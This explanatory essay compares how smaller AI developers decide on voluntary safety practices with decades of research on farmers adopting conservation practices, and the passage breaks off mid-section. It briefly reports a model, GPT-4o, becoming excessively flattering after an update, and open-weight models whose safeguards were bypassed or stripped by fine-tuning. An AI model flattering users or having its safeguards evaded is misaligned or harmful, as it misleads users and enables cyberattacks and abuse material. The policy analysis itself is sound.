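# Why smaller AI developers adopt or ignore voluntary safety practices: evidence from farming and from AI

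## Smaller AI developers, voluntary safety practices and the comparison with farming

Voluntary safety practices in artificial intelligence (AI) are steps that developers take to reduce harm from their systems without being legally required to, such as testing a model before release or publishing an account of its risks. Public debate about these practices centres on frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Most AI developers train less capable models, adapt models that others have published, or build products on models they rent. The heaviest legal duties mostly apply above thresholds that these developers do not reach, so they largely decide for themselves what to do about safety.

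There is little research on how smaller AI developers decide whether to adopt voluntary safety practices. Farming has a much longer record of a similar problem. Since the 1930s, public bodies in the United States have used advice, payment and the prospect of regulation to get independent landowners to protect soil and water, and researchers have studied the results for decades. How much of that evidence applies to AI depends on who the developers are, what the practices require of them, and how similar an AI firm's situation is to that of a farm beside a river.

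### Who the smaller developers are

A smaller AI developer is a person or organisation, other than a frontier developer, that trains or fine-tunes AI models or builds products on them. The category includes both large start-ups and people working alone.

Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, trains its own models. Its Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers (also called weights) that a model learns in training. In *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety in Silicon Valley*, Shen (2026) reported analysts' view that the model could narrow the gap with the United States within weeks. Kimi K3 is open-weight, which means that anyone can download its parameters and change them. Few people would call Moonshot small. It is included here only because a handful of companies are ahead of it, and its behaviour is a poor guide to what a firm of five people will do.

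Downstream developers build on models that someone else trained. The medical-software company Nabla fine-tuned Whisper, OpenAI's open-weight speech-recognition model, training it further on medical language so that Nabla's product could transcribe consultations. Sierra, a San Francisco company, built its customer-service agents (programs that use a model to carry out a task in several steps) on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and other suppliers.

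Open-source hobbyists are another kind of smaller developer. Simon Willison, who maintains LLM, a command-line tool for sending prompts to models, fits the term only loosely, since his site carries a sponsor's notice. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Willison (2026) describes using LLM to prompt Moonshot's newest model, on the day it appeared, for a drawing of a pelican on a bicycle.

Nobody has a good count of smaller AI developers. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), the proceedings of a San Francisco workshop on open models, reports that the number of generative-model repositories on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, rose from 160,000 in January 2023 to 1.57 million in November 2024. This is only a rough indicator of the number of developers, because one person can own many repositories and many are inactive.

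### Four practices and the work they take

Testing a model before release means finding out what people could make it do. The computing can be cheap. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs models through simulated company networks to see how far each can carry an attack. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a run of 100 million tokens (the fragments of text by which suppliers bill) at about $85 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. Even ten runs with Opus 4.6 would cost only about $850. The main expenses are the network, which experts had to build, and people who can interpret the results, and a small firm is unlikely to have either.

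A company in Nabla's position may not find ready-made safety tools. François and colleagues report that safety tools for open models overlap and often do not work together, which adds development time. Closed models usually reach the customer with content filters already in place, so this extra work mostly affects developers who build on open models. Developers who fine-tune a model also cannot rely on the original developer's tests. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that even harmless fine-tuning can bring out harmful behaviour in a model that was fairly safe as published. A company like Nabla would therefore have to test the model again.

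Developers usually document risks in a model card, which is published with the model and describes its uses, limits and risks. Writing one takes days. Someone has to record what went into the model, what it is for, how it did on tests and where it fails, then do it again for the next version. Candour may be harder than the writing, since a frank card shows customers and rivals the model's faults. Casper and colleagues complain that cards often omit basic facts, such as how much training data the developer filtered. Some companies also publish a safety framework, a policy on how they will assess and limit severe risks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve companies with one, including Magic, Naver, G42 and Cohere. None of these four is a frontier developer, so smaller companies can publish a framework too.

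Securing model weights means preventing their theft by restricting which staff and machines can reach the files, logging access and watching for intruders. A developer that publishes its weights only has to do this until release. Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3.1 Pro from 23 October 2026 and released the weights on 4 November, so there were twelve days of public service in which theft could have put the model into other hands early. A company like Sierra, which rents its models, has to guard access keys and customer data instead. Security costs also burden some developers more than others. Researchers at RAND, a US policy institute, doubt that self-regulation is adequate under competitive pressure, but they also warn that overly strict security rules could shut small firms out.

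To report an incident, a developer has to notice that something went wrong, work out why, and tell someone outside the company. That takes logs, someone assigned to read them, and somewhere to send the report. Channels for receiving reports barely exist, and the Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, describes AI's mechanisms for sharing such information as being at an early stage. Fear of blame also discourages reporting. *Beyond Training* (2026) draws on aviation, where reporting is separate from liability and independent investigators look into accidents. It warns that when the same body plays several roles, operators tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them. The publisher of an open-weight model may never hear of an incident, because the copies run on other people's machines.

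### Why developers behind the frontier matter

Smaller developers' safety practices matter because their best models are months, rather than years, behind the leading ones. Raschka (2026) measured this gap in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by counting the days since a publicly available closed model first reached an open-weight model's score on a common index of test results. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. These figures compare only public releases, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

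Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind the leading models depend on how the gap is measured. Mantell and Stewart (2026), writing in the research group Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, estimated that the gap in cybersecurity was six to seven months in October. The leading open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160 on Epoch's index, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Some of those scores rest on only a few tests. AISI tested somewhat older models and found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Public tests may also understate the gap. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison across 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private questions.

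On any of these estimates, the gap is a short delay. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated cyberattacks without human help, and gave access only to selected defenders. Five months later, anyone could download Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which had strong abilities of the same kind. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, got past its safeguards with simple techniques in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, so their comparison with Anthropic's own models deserves some caution. But a separate experiment by Epoch AI also found strong capabilities. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

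Only a few smaller developers publish models of that strength. The rest matter because they decide what reaches users. François and colleagues point to medical speech-to-text products, some of which have put racial commentary and made-up treatments into patients' records. No safety framework at a frontier developer would have caught these errors, so someone building or installing the product had to check it.

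There is a reasonable case for leaving smaller AI developers alone. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which takes its models from nuclear governance, argues that international rules for frontier AI can concentrate on five to ten of the world's biggest companies, because frontier training requires scarce and expensive chips. It adds that the supply chain is more concentrated than the one for fissile material. Many of its steps have only one to three companies, while each of the nuclear goods under export control has six to 59 manufacturers. A regulator with a small staff would achieve more by visiting the few biggest companies than by writing to thousands of smaller ones.

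That argument is strong when a dangerous capability first appears and weaker a few months later, when a company outside the ten publishes something similar. One could add the main open-weight publishers to the list, and it would stay short because use of open models is heavily concentrated on a few of them, as the newsletter Interconnects AI observes. The longer list would still not cover what people do with the models after downloading them. Casper and colleagues point to thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable their safeguards, and to modified image models that have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. The publishers can make such changes harder, but they cannot prevent them or take the models back.

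### Farm conservation as a comparison

Writers on AI governance usually look to other industries for guidance. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear technology, and names aviation and the internet as other frequent comparisons. On voluntary measures in particular, *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws eight lessons from aviation and nuclear power for frontier AI companies. The comparison is reasonable for those companies because airlines and nuclear operators are also few and large. The nuclear operators' worldwide association has about 130 members, and in the United States an industry institute evaluates each plant and scores it from one to four, which nobody could do for a million model repositories.

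The 2022 US agricultural census counted about 1.9 million farms. Rain washes soil, fertiliser and manure off their fields into streams, and the damage appears far away, as silt in a reservoir or algae in a bay. Each farm adds a little to this diffuse pollution, and it is seldom practical to trace a given load of nitrogen back to one field.

The federal Soil Conservation Service, founded in the 1930s, set out to change what farmers did on land the government did not own. It promoted conservation practices, which are farming methods that protect soil, water or habitat. A typical practice is planting cover crops such as rye or clover after the harvest so that their roots hold the soil through the winter. Much of this work has relied on extension agents and cost-share. Extension agents, usually publicly funded, bring research findings to farmers and help apply them. Cost-share is a public payment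 that covers part of a practice's cost, as under the federal Environmental Quality Incentives Program.

In farm research, adoption means putting a practice into use, as distinct from approving of it or promising it, and disadoption means giving it up. A peer effect is the influence of other producers' behaviour on a producer's choice. Additionality is the share of the practice under a programme that would not have happened without the programme. A farmer who is paid for cover crops that were already growing contributes none. The background threat is the prospect that regulation will follow if voluntary action falls short.

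Farm conservation has had only limited success, so it isn't a model to copy. Prokopy, Floress and colleagues (2019), in *Adoption of agricultural conservation practices in the United States*, reviewed 35 years of quantitative studies and observed that most watersheds still had too few practices in the right places more than eighty years after the Service began. The record is valuable because it is long and because researchers measured the failures as well as the successes.

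### Where the comparison holds and where it may fail

Farming and AI development are most alike in that some of the harm falls on other people, so whoever pays to prevent it gets only part of the benefit. A farmer who lets soil wash away loses some future yield, but the town downstream pays to clean the water. A developer whose transcription product invents a treatment may lose a customer, but the patient is left with a false medical record.

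Monitoring is hard in both farming and AI. An inspector can put a meter on a factory's pipe but can't meter the runoff from a hillside, and no one can centrally monitor how an open-weight model is used once it is on private machines. Developers who rent a closed model are easier to monitor than most farmers, because the model's supplier can see their traffic and cut them off, while few farmers have a supplier who can see what happens in their fields.

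The comparison with farming is weaker for thin margins. A grain farmer takes the market price and cannot charge more for having planted rye. Developers who compete on price may be in the same position. On tasks that both models solved reliably, AISI put the cost per task, at the model makers' advertised prices, at $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. A business selling at the lower price has little money to spare for testers. A start-up funded by investors, however, expects to lose money for years and is constrained instead by the time before its next release.

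The comparison is also weaker because AI safety practices can become outdated faster than farming skills. A farmer who learns to manage cover crops can use the skill for the rest of a working life, while a developer's test suite may be out of date within months. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) describes auditing a model before release as a moving target for this reason. Farm studies that follow a practice over several seasons to see whether it lasts have no obvious equivalent for practices that keep changing.

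Every farmer must buy seed, but copying costs almost nothing in AI, so one company's safety filter can serve thousands of others. In 2026 the French developer Mistral published such a filter, a small open-weight classifier that screens text and images, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Cost-share might therefore do more per dollar by paying for shared tools than by paying developers individually. But flawed models can be copied just as easily. When OpenAI found in April 2025 that an update had made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering, it went back to the earlier version. It could not do that for copies people had already downloaded of gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which was being downloaded more than three million times a month.

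Unlike farms, AI models and companies also cross borders. A conservation officer knows that a farm will be in the same county next year, under the same law, whoever owns it. But a company in Paris may fine-tune a model from a developer in Beijing, and a company in Ohio may then build it into a product. It may be unclear which of the three should have tested the model.

Farmers can also see a neighbour's green field from the road in January and judge for themselves how the crop did in spring. Outsiders can't see whether an AI developer has tested a model or secured its weights unless the developer chooses to publish that information. Model cards are public, so peer effects could plausibly influence documentation but hardly affect security.

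The most serious difference is how harms add up. Runoff is chronic and roughly cumulative. If half the farms in a watershed plant cover crops, the river gets perhaps half the benefit, and a programme that persuades a few more farms does some good. Errors in medical transcription add up in much the same way. The risk from models that can write cyberattacks is different because attackers need only one such model released without safeguards, however many other developers adopt them.

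## Economic models of why a voluntary practice is adopted

Economic models of adoption assume that a producer, such as a farmer or a software firm, takes up a practice if and only if it leaves the producer better off. The assumption is crude, but it leads to definite predictions about how quickly a practice should spread and when a subsidy or the prospect of regulation should affect adoption.

### How a profitable practice spreads

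The standard example is hybrid corn. Breeders inbreed separate lines of corn for several years and then cross them, which produces seed that yields more than the open-pollinated corn farmers had grown. Iowa farmers planted hybrids on 6 per cent of their corn land in 1935 and on 90 per cent in 1940. Alabama farmers began about twelve years later than Iowa farmers and took twice as long to switch.

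Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, compared 31 states by fitting the same S-shaped curve, the logistic, to the record of each:

P(t) = K / (1 + e^(−(a + bt)))

P(t) is the percentage of corn land under hybrids in year t, K is the ceiling at which that percentage settles, and e is a constant, about 2.718. The parameter b sets the speed of the change, and a shifts the whole curve earlier or later. The percentage grows at a rate of b × P × (1 − P/K), so growth is slow while few farmers have switched, fastest at half the ceiling, and slow again when few are left to switch.

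Because *a* is hard to interpret by itself, Griliches dated each state's start from the year it reached 10 per cent of its ceiling. Iowa started in about 1936, with a speed of 1.02 and a ceiling of 100 per cent. These values give a curve that reaches 5 per cent in 1935, 55 per cent in 1938 and 90 per cent in 1940, and the 1935 and 1940 values are close to the recorded figures. Alabama started in about 1948, with a speed of 0.51 and a ceiling of 80 per cent. An area takes four years to go from 12 to 88 per cent of its ceiling at a speed of 1, and eight years at a speed of 0.5.

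When farmers began using hybrid corn depended mostly on seed sellers. Breeders had to develop hybrids separately for each region, and seed companies went first to the places where they could sell most. Griliches thought it unfair to call southern farmers slow, because they could not buy good hybrids until the mid-1940s. How fast use spread and where it levelled off depended on what farmers stood to gain. Griliches (1960), *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, put the yield advantage at 15 to 20 per cent almost everywhere, so the gain was larger on good land. A 15 per cent gain is nine bushels an acre on a farm that harvests 60, but three on a farm that harvests 20. In the dry western parts of Kansas, Nebraska and South Dakota, use levelled off at 30 to 60 per cent because hybrids were profitable only on the better or irrigated fields.

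Separating when adoption starts from how fast it spreads is useful for AI too. A small developer that never tests its models for dangerous capabilities may be unwilling, or it may have nothing suitable to buy, like an Alabama farmer in 1940. A low adoption figure doesn't distinguish between the two. The overlapping and incompatible safety tools that François and colleagues describe suggest that some developers lack suitable tools.

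Economists still dispute how far profit explains why farmers adopted hybrid corn. Sutch (2008), in *Henry Agard Wallace, the Iowa Corn Yield Tests*, re-examined trials in which Iowa farmers had grown hybrid and open-pollinated corn in adjacent fields. The hybrids yielded more in nearly every district and year. But farmers had to buy hybrid seed each season instead of saving their own, and Sutch argues that in 1936 the extra yield did not clearly cover the extra cost. He credits the early adoption to a campaign by the US Department of Agriculture under Henry A. Wallace, who had founded the largest hybrid-seed company and still had money in it. The droughts of 1934 and 1936 then followed, and one hybrid survived them conspicuously well. Griliches had no yield figures from those first years, so Sutch's objection is serious for Iowa before 1937. It matters much less for Griliches's comparison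 of Iowa with Alabama a decade later.

The shape of the curve cannot settle the dispute. Sutch points out that Edwin Mansfield, another economist, derived the same logistic curve from a model of contagion, in which a producer is more likely to switch the more of its neighbours have done so. Griliches himself used the curve only as a convenient summary. An S-shaped rise in the share of developers publishing model cards would not show whether the cards were profitable or whether developers were copying one another.

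The logistic curve also never falls, so it cannot describe users abandoning a practice. Griliches counted land planted with any hybrid, although breeders kept replacing old varieties with better ones. A count of developers who test before release would similarly not show changes in the tests, and would include developers still running outdated ones.

### What makes a practice easy to take up

The sociologist Everett Rogers described practices by five attributes, each as the potential adopter sees it. Relative advantage is how much better the practice seems than what it replaces. Compatibility is how well it fits the adopter's existing methods and values, and complexity is how hard it is to understand and use. Trialability is how easily someone can try it on a small scale. Observability is how visible its results are to others.

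Pannell, Pardey and Hurley (2020), in *Private Incentives for Sustainable Agriculture*, group these into two factors, relative advantage and trialability. Relative advantage largely determines how many producers eventually adopt a practice, and trialability mainly determines how soon. They count anything that makes a trial easier to learn from as part of trialability. They contrast zero tillage (sowing without ploughing) with cover crops. In 2010 and 2011, US farmers used zero tillage or a closely related method on about 40 per cent of the land under the four main crops, and cover crops on less than 2 per cent. Both practices protect soil and water, but zero tillage also makes money for many farmers within a few years.

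Hybrid corn was easy to try, and almost every Iowa farmer began by planting it on part of the corn land, which let them compare the harvests in the autumn. A developer can try a safety practice on one product just as easily, but it will learn less, because if the product causes no trouble, it can't tell whether testing prevented an accident or none would have happened anyway. The developer learns more when a test finds a fault it can fix before release, so practices that regularly find such faults should spread faster than those that guard against rare disasters.

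### When to advise, pay, regulate or do nothing

Hybrid corn needed little public money once the seed existed, because the farmers who planted it kept the gain. But conservation and safety practices often cost the producer more than they return. Pannell (2008), in *Public Benefits, Private Benefits, and Policy Mechanism Choice for Land-Use Change*, considers what a public body should do in that situation. He plots each proposed change by its private and public net benefits. Private net benefit is the landholder's gains minus costs, before any subsidy or penalty. Public net benefit is everyone else's gains minus costs, excluding the cost of running the programme.

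| Effect on the producer | Effect on everyone else | What Pannell recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Small gain | Large gain | Advise |
| Large gain | Gain | Do nothing, because producers will soon adopt anyway |
| Small loss | Large gain | Pay for the change, or charge producers who do not make it |
| Loss at least as large as the public gain | Gain | Develop a better or cheaper practice, or do nothing |
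| Small gain | Large loss | Discourage the change by regulation or tax |
| Gain larger than the public loss | Loss | Do nothing, or use a flexible charge such as a pollution tax |
| Loss | Loss | Do nothing |

A hypothetical start-up with twelve employees illustrates how the grid works. It is deciding whether to evaluate a model before release. The evaluation would cost $70,000 in work and delay, and the founders expect $40,000 in benefits from reassuring customers and catching faults early. The private net benefit is −$30,000, so they release the model without evaluating it.

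Advice will not change that decision, because the founders have calculated correctly. If the evaluation would spare other people $100,000 of harm, a public body could justify paying for it. Pannell would have it pay just enough to change the decision, which here means covering the start-up's $30,000 loss. Any more would give the firm money without changing what it does, and would leave less for the next firm. If the evaluation would prevent only $20,000 of harm, its cost would exceed its combined benefit to the firm and everyone else, and a subsidy would be a mistake. A public body could still pay researchers to make evaluations cheaper. Halving the cost to $35,000 would turn the start-up's loss into a $5,000 gain, and advice might then be enough to persuade the founders.

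A producer might not adopt a profitable practice, because learning it also has a cost. Pannell's learning costs include anything that stands in the way of the switch, including the work of gathering information and the difficulty of raising money up front. A start-up would not spend $10,000 learning how to evaluate a model if it would gain only $5,000 from doing so. In Pannell's formula, the payment needed to get a producer to switch is the producer's loss plus the learning cost, or the learning cost alone if the practice would otherwise be profitable.

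Learning costs also delay adoption. For illustration, Pannell assumes that the wait in years is 50 divided by the yearly gain per hectare after subtracting a $10 learning cost. Farmers would then adopt a practice worth $15 a hectare after ten years, and one worth $60 after one year. Advice that brings adoption forward by two years is therefore useful in the first case but adds little in the second. Payments and advice both achieve most where the private net benefit is near zero, because a small change in circumstances there can change the decision. The exact boundaries depend on invented parameters, and the range of projects that Pannell found worth advising on was sensitive to them.

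Public bodies often choose the wrong practices to promote. In case studies of Australia's National Action Plan for Salinity and Water Quality, Pannell commonly found officials offering grants or advice for changes that cost farmers far too much. Few farmers made the changes, and the programme missed its environmental targets. Pannell argues that environmental managers make this mistake because they think about the public benefit and neglect what the landholder gains or loses. An AI institute would make the same mistake if it ranked safety practices by the harm they prevent without working out what each would cost a firm of twelve people.

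The grid also covers changes that a public body wants to stop. A developer that strips the safeguards from an open-weight model and sells access to it gains a little but may cause great harm, so advice is pointless and the case for a ban or penalty is strong. For practices that a public body wants to encourage, Pannell treats subsidies and pollution charges as interchangeable, because either can make adopting the practice cheaper than not adopting it. The choice between them depends on who has the right to the clean river, which he regards as a political question.

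The grid depends on knowing how producers will respond, and Pannell later helped build a tool to estimate this. *ADOPT* (Kuehne, Llewellyn and colleagues, 2011) describes the Adoption and Diffusion Outcome Prediction Tool, which estimates what share of a group of farmers will eventually use a practice and how long that will take. The user answers questions about the practice and the farmers. Answers about learning, such as how many of the farmers pay for advice and how easily they could try the practice on a small area, affect only the time taken to reach that share, while answers about advantage affect both the time and the share. Kuehne and colleagues left out age, because studies disagree about the direction of its effect, and education, because users would struggle to find the data.

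*Predicting adoption of new farming practices* (Pannell, 2012) reports that the list had settled at 22 questions and that the team was pleased with how the model performed against the real-world data they could find. According to the website for *ADOPT*, run by CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, the tool is for populations and cannot predict what an individual farmer will do. Someone planning a programme for smaller AI developers could use most of the same questions, but the tool's percentages would mean little because the team calibrated it on farms.

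### The threat of regulation

A government that has no money for subsidies may still be able to change the producer's sum. Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, model a polluter that can accept a voluntary standard or refuse it and risk a compulsory one. The firm accepts if

C ≤ p × R

where C is the net cost of the voluntary standard, R is the cost of being regulated, and p is the probability of regulation if the firm refuses. The firm may accept a standard that does nothing for its profits because the alternative is worse.

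The invented start-up loses $30,000 by evaluating its model. Suppose a regulator tells the firm that it faces a 20 per cent chance of an order costing it $200,000 if it does not evaluate, and no chance of one if it does. Evaluating then saves the firm an expected $40,000 (0.2 × $200,000), which leaves it $10,000 better off than refusing, without a public subsidy. The firm would gain from evaluating whenever the chance of an order was above 15 per cent.

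The threat of legislation affects how much a firm agrees to do, as well as whether it agrees. Using an earlier version of the model, Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, found that the more likely legislation is, the more pollution control a firm will generally agree to. When legislation is unlikely, a regulator may have to settle for a weaker standard than the law would have set, especially if the firm is the better bargainer. A signed voluntary agreement is therefore poor evidence that an industry is doing much.

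Waiting has a value that this simple condition leaves out. Segerson (1998), in *Voluntary vs. Mandatory Approaches to Nonpoint Pollution Control*, applies the idea to a farmer who has one period in which to meet a water-quality target before the government may step in. A farmer who joins the voluntary programme pays the cost C in both periods, less a cost-share s. A farmer who refuses pays nothing in the first period and then, with probability p, pays the cost R of compulsory controls in the second. The farmer joins if

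2C(1 − s) ≤ p × R

If compulsory controls would cost the same as voluntary ones, the smallest share of the cost that the government can cover and still persuade the farmer to volunteer is 1 − p/2, where p is the probability of regulation. The government has to cover the whole cost if there is no threat of regulation, and three quarters if there is an even chance of it. Even when regulation is certain, the government has to cover half, because a farmer who refuses avoids the cost for one period. Segerson assumes that the farmer gains nothing privately from cleaner water. She notes that such gains would be easy to add, and they would reduce the subsidy needed.

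Similarly, if the start-up had to evaluate two releases before any order could arrive, it would lose $60,000, and a threat worth $40,000 would no longer persuade it.

Segerson and Wu (2003), in *Nonpoint Pollution Control*, consider a government threat to tax farmers on the pollution in their shared river if they miss a target. If the tax stops as soon as the river meets the target, a farmer loses nothing by waiting for the tax and cleaning up then. The threat works only if farmers who wait end up worse off than those who clean up voluntarily, for example because the tax also covers pollution well below the target, so those who waited keep paying after they meet it. By the same reasoning, a law that would merely require developers to start testing next year gives them no reason to start this year.

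The models mostly treat p, the probability of legislation, as given. In Glachant (2003), *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats*, it depends on lobbying, so an industry can spend money to remove the threat. A twelve-person firm could hardly do that alone, though it could join an association that did.

The threatened rule also has to apply to the firm. If it exempts companies below a certain size, R is zero for the start-up however likely the rule is, and adopting the practice would again lose the founders $30,000. Lawmakers mostly spare smaller developers the heaviest duties, which removes this reason for them to act voluntarily. Other kinds of threat might still give them one. Segerson and Wu find that their results hold if the government threatens to cut farmers' subsidies instead of taxing them, and an exempt start-up could similarly fear losing a public grant or contract.

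### Why small firms free ride

Regulators rarely threaten small firms one at a time. Suppose that legislators will look at how many firms test their models when deciding whether to regulate the start-up's whole industry, and that the chance of regulation is again 20 per cent. One firm's decision to test might lower that chance by 0.05 percentage points, to 19.95 per cent. With $200,000 at stake, that reduction is worth $100, so the start-up would lose $29,900 by testing.

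Even if the founders are sure that regulation would hurt them, their decision to test depends on how much their own testing would reduce the probability of regulation. If 400 such firms all tested and their effects added up, the threat would disappear, and each firm would be $10,000 better off than if none had tested. But each firm would do even better if it skipped testing while the other 399 tested.

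Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, show that free riding need not wreck a voluntary scheme. In their example, two identical firms each emit 10 units of pollution and earn $100. The regulator wants total emissions down from 20 units to 16 and will otherwise tax emissions at $4 a unit. The firms' earnings depend on who takes part:

| | Firm 2 takes part | Firm 2 refuses |
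|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 takes part** | $96 each | Firm 1 $84, firm 2 $100 |
| **Firm 1 refuses** | Firm 1 $100, firm 2 $84 | $64 each |

Firm 1 does better to refuse if firm 2 takes part. If firm 2 refuses, firm 1 earns $84 by making the whole cut itself, compared with $64 if it pays the tax. In the stable outcome, one firm therefore makes the whole cut and the other makes none. This meets the target but wastes money, because cutting four units at one firm costs $16, while cutting two at each would cost $8 in total. Dawson and Segerson find the same pattern with more firms, where a subgroup meets the target and the rest free ride.

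A firm in the example takes part because its refusal would bring on the tax. The largest publishers of open-weight models may be in that position, since lawmakers would notice if one pulled out, but the twelve-person start-up is not. Dawson and Segerson treat firms as identical, so their model can't predict which ones will free ride. However, they cite a European Environment Agency survey that found considerable free riding among small and medium-sized firms when a trade association had made the agreement. The agency thought this might do little harm to the environmental results but could make the agreements unstable.

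That reassurance holds for harms such as river pollution, where one producer can make up for another by cutting its own pollution further. But where a single unsafe release is enough to cause the harm, as with models that can write cyberattacks, a scheme that all but a few firms join may achieve very little.

Threatening a group of farmers with a tax has another weakness. Segerson and Wu find that when the tax cannot be backdated, which is the usual case, farmers may settle into meeting the target, missing it, or meeting it while some of them free ride. Each outcome is stable once farmers expect it. Backdating the tax to when they missed the target can remove the bad outcomes, because every farmer then owes tax for that period.

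### Conditions for a voluntary farm programme to work

In *When Is Reliance on Voluntary Approaches in Agriculture Likely to Be Effective?*, Segerson (2013) draws three conditions for success from the research on voluntary farm programmes. The programme must give the producers it targets a strong enough incentive to take part. It must set clear standards that ensure additionality (gains that would not have happened without the programme) and avoid slippage, where a gain in one place leads to a loss in another. For example, a farmer might accept money to retire one field and then plough up a second. Someone must also monitor the outcomes.

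Segerson concludes that voluntary approaches are likely to work only where there is enough market demand, substantial public money, or the political will to regulate if they fail. The hypothetical start-up would need a customer that insisted on testing, a grant of $30,000, or a believable threat of regulation that applied to firms of its size.

The standards would also need careful design. A grant for "testing" would go first to developers who already test, and that money would fund no additional testing. Slippage could also occur if a firm tested the product named in its application but shipped an untested variant. Monitoring is probably the hardest condition to meet for AI, because a funder can check that a developer ran an evaluation much more easily than it can find out whether harm decreased.

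### What the models leave out

Pannell and colleagues list social approval, personal integrity and work-life balance among farmers' goals, alongside money, and they count self-image among the things that make a practice attractive. Pannell's grid covers these motives, because private net benefit includes a landholder's attitude to the environment. If the start-up's founders would pay $30,000 to be the kind of people who test their models, they break even. But nobody can observe that amount. An analyst who infers it from the founders' decision to test could explain any decision the same way, and so could not use the model to predict what a developer will do.

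Griliches thought that personality and social position might well determine which farmers tried hybrids first, but that these differences largely cancelled out when regions were compared, so profit explained the pattern. This is plausible for regions with thousands of farms, but less so for open-weight models, where a few publishers account for most of the use and one founder's convictions could affect millions of downloads.

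The models also assume that someone calculates whether the practice is worth adopting. Pannell and colleagues cite a study of dairy farmers who took on up to 30 learning projects in a year and gave minor decisions very little time. A twelve-person AI firm is probably no different. It may keep releasing models untested because it always has, without comparing $70,000 with $40,000. Habit can also lead a firm to test its models, if an evaluation is built into its software and nobody bothers to switch it off.

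When a firm does calculate, it has to rely on its own guesses. The start-up's decision depends on how likely the founders think an order is, whatever the regulator intends. If they put the chance at 10 per cent when it is really 20, the threat seems worth $20,000 and they don't test. They may be just as wrong about the $40,000, and they will learn slowly from experience because most untested releases cause no visible trouble.

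## What surveys of farmers say about who adopts

Economists usually infer producers' reasons from what they did, while sociologists have tended to ask them. In the early 1940s Bryce Ryan, a sociologist at Iowa State College, wanted to know how farmers had come to plant hybrid corn. According to Iowa State University's *Changing How We Understand Change*, he assigned his research assistant, Neal Gross, to interview 300 farmers in Scranton and Grand Junction, two communities in central Iowa. Their results shaped the work of American extension agents for the next sixty years, and researchers have since asked tens of thousands of farmers similar questions about conservation practices.

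### How Iowa farmers came to plant hybrid corn

Hybrid seed spread quickly in Iowa, but Ryan and Gross, in *Acceptance and diffusion of hybrid corn seed in two Iowa communities*, found that some farmers began using it a decade or more before others. Much of the delay came after farmers knew about the seed. In *The Diffusion Process*, Bohlen and Beal (1957) put the average time between hearing of hybrid seed and trying it at about five years. Farmers' first plantings averaged about six acres. *How Farm People Accept New Ideas*, the extension handbook that their paper supplemented, gives an average of seven years from awareness to adoption, which would leave about two years for trying the seed.

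Ryan and Gross found that farmers most often first heard about the seed from salesmen, but that neighbours did most to persuade them to plant it. When Bohlen and Beal combined 35 American studies of farm and household practices, from fertiliser to deep freezers, however, salesmen and dealers ranked last as a source of information at every stage of adoption. Farmers most often learned that a practice existed from newspapers, magazines and broadcasts, and turned to neighbours and friends when deciding whether it would suit them. Government agencies, mainly the extension service, ranked second throughout.

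In the case of hybrid corn, the influence of salesmen is hard to separate from that of neighbours. Pioneer, the seed company founded by Henry A. Wallace, recruited respected farmers to sell to people they knew and gave away eight-pound bags of seed, according to DTN Progressive Farmer's *Pioneer Turns 100* (2026). It also offered doubtful farmers enough free seed for half their corn land, in return for half of the extra harvest. Sutch notes that the company typically made this offer to only one farmer on each lane, hoping that the others would see the result. If a farmer told Gross that a neighbour had persuaded him, that neighbour may have been part of Pioneer's sales plan. Farmers were also answering from memory, sometimes about events ten years earlier.

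Farmers seldom named the first adopters as a source of advice. In Bohlen and Beal's summary, a community had two or three of these innovators, who had large farms, money they could afford to lose and contacts elsewhere. Other farmers watched them, but for advice they more often named someone much like themselves who had adopted slightly earlier and could not afford many mistakes.

### Counting the results of 93 studies

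Unlike hybrid corn, many conservation practices are not profitable, so different kinds of farmers might adopt them. To find out who does, Prokopy and colleagues screened 1,632 studies and kept those with figures on what American farmers had done, not just what they were willing to do. The remaining 93 studies, from 1982 to 2017, covered 42,229 farmers.

Most of these studies test several possible explanations at once. The reviewers broke them down into 5,417 results, each linking one characteristic, such as farm size, to one outcome, such as whether the farmer tests the soil. They then summarised the results in two ways.

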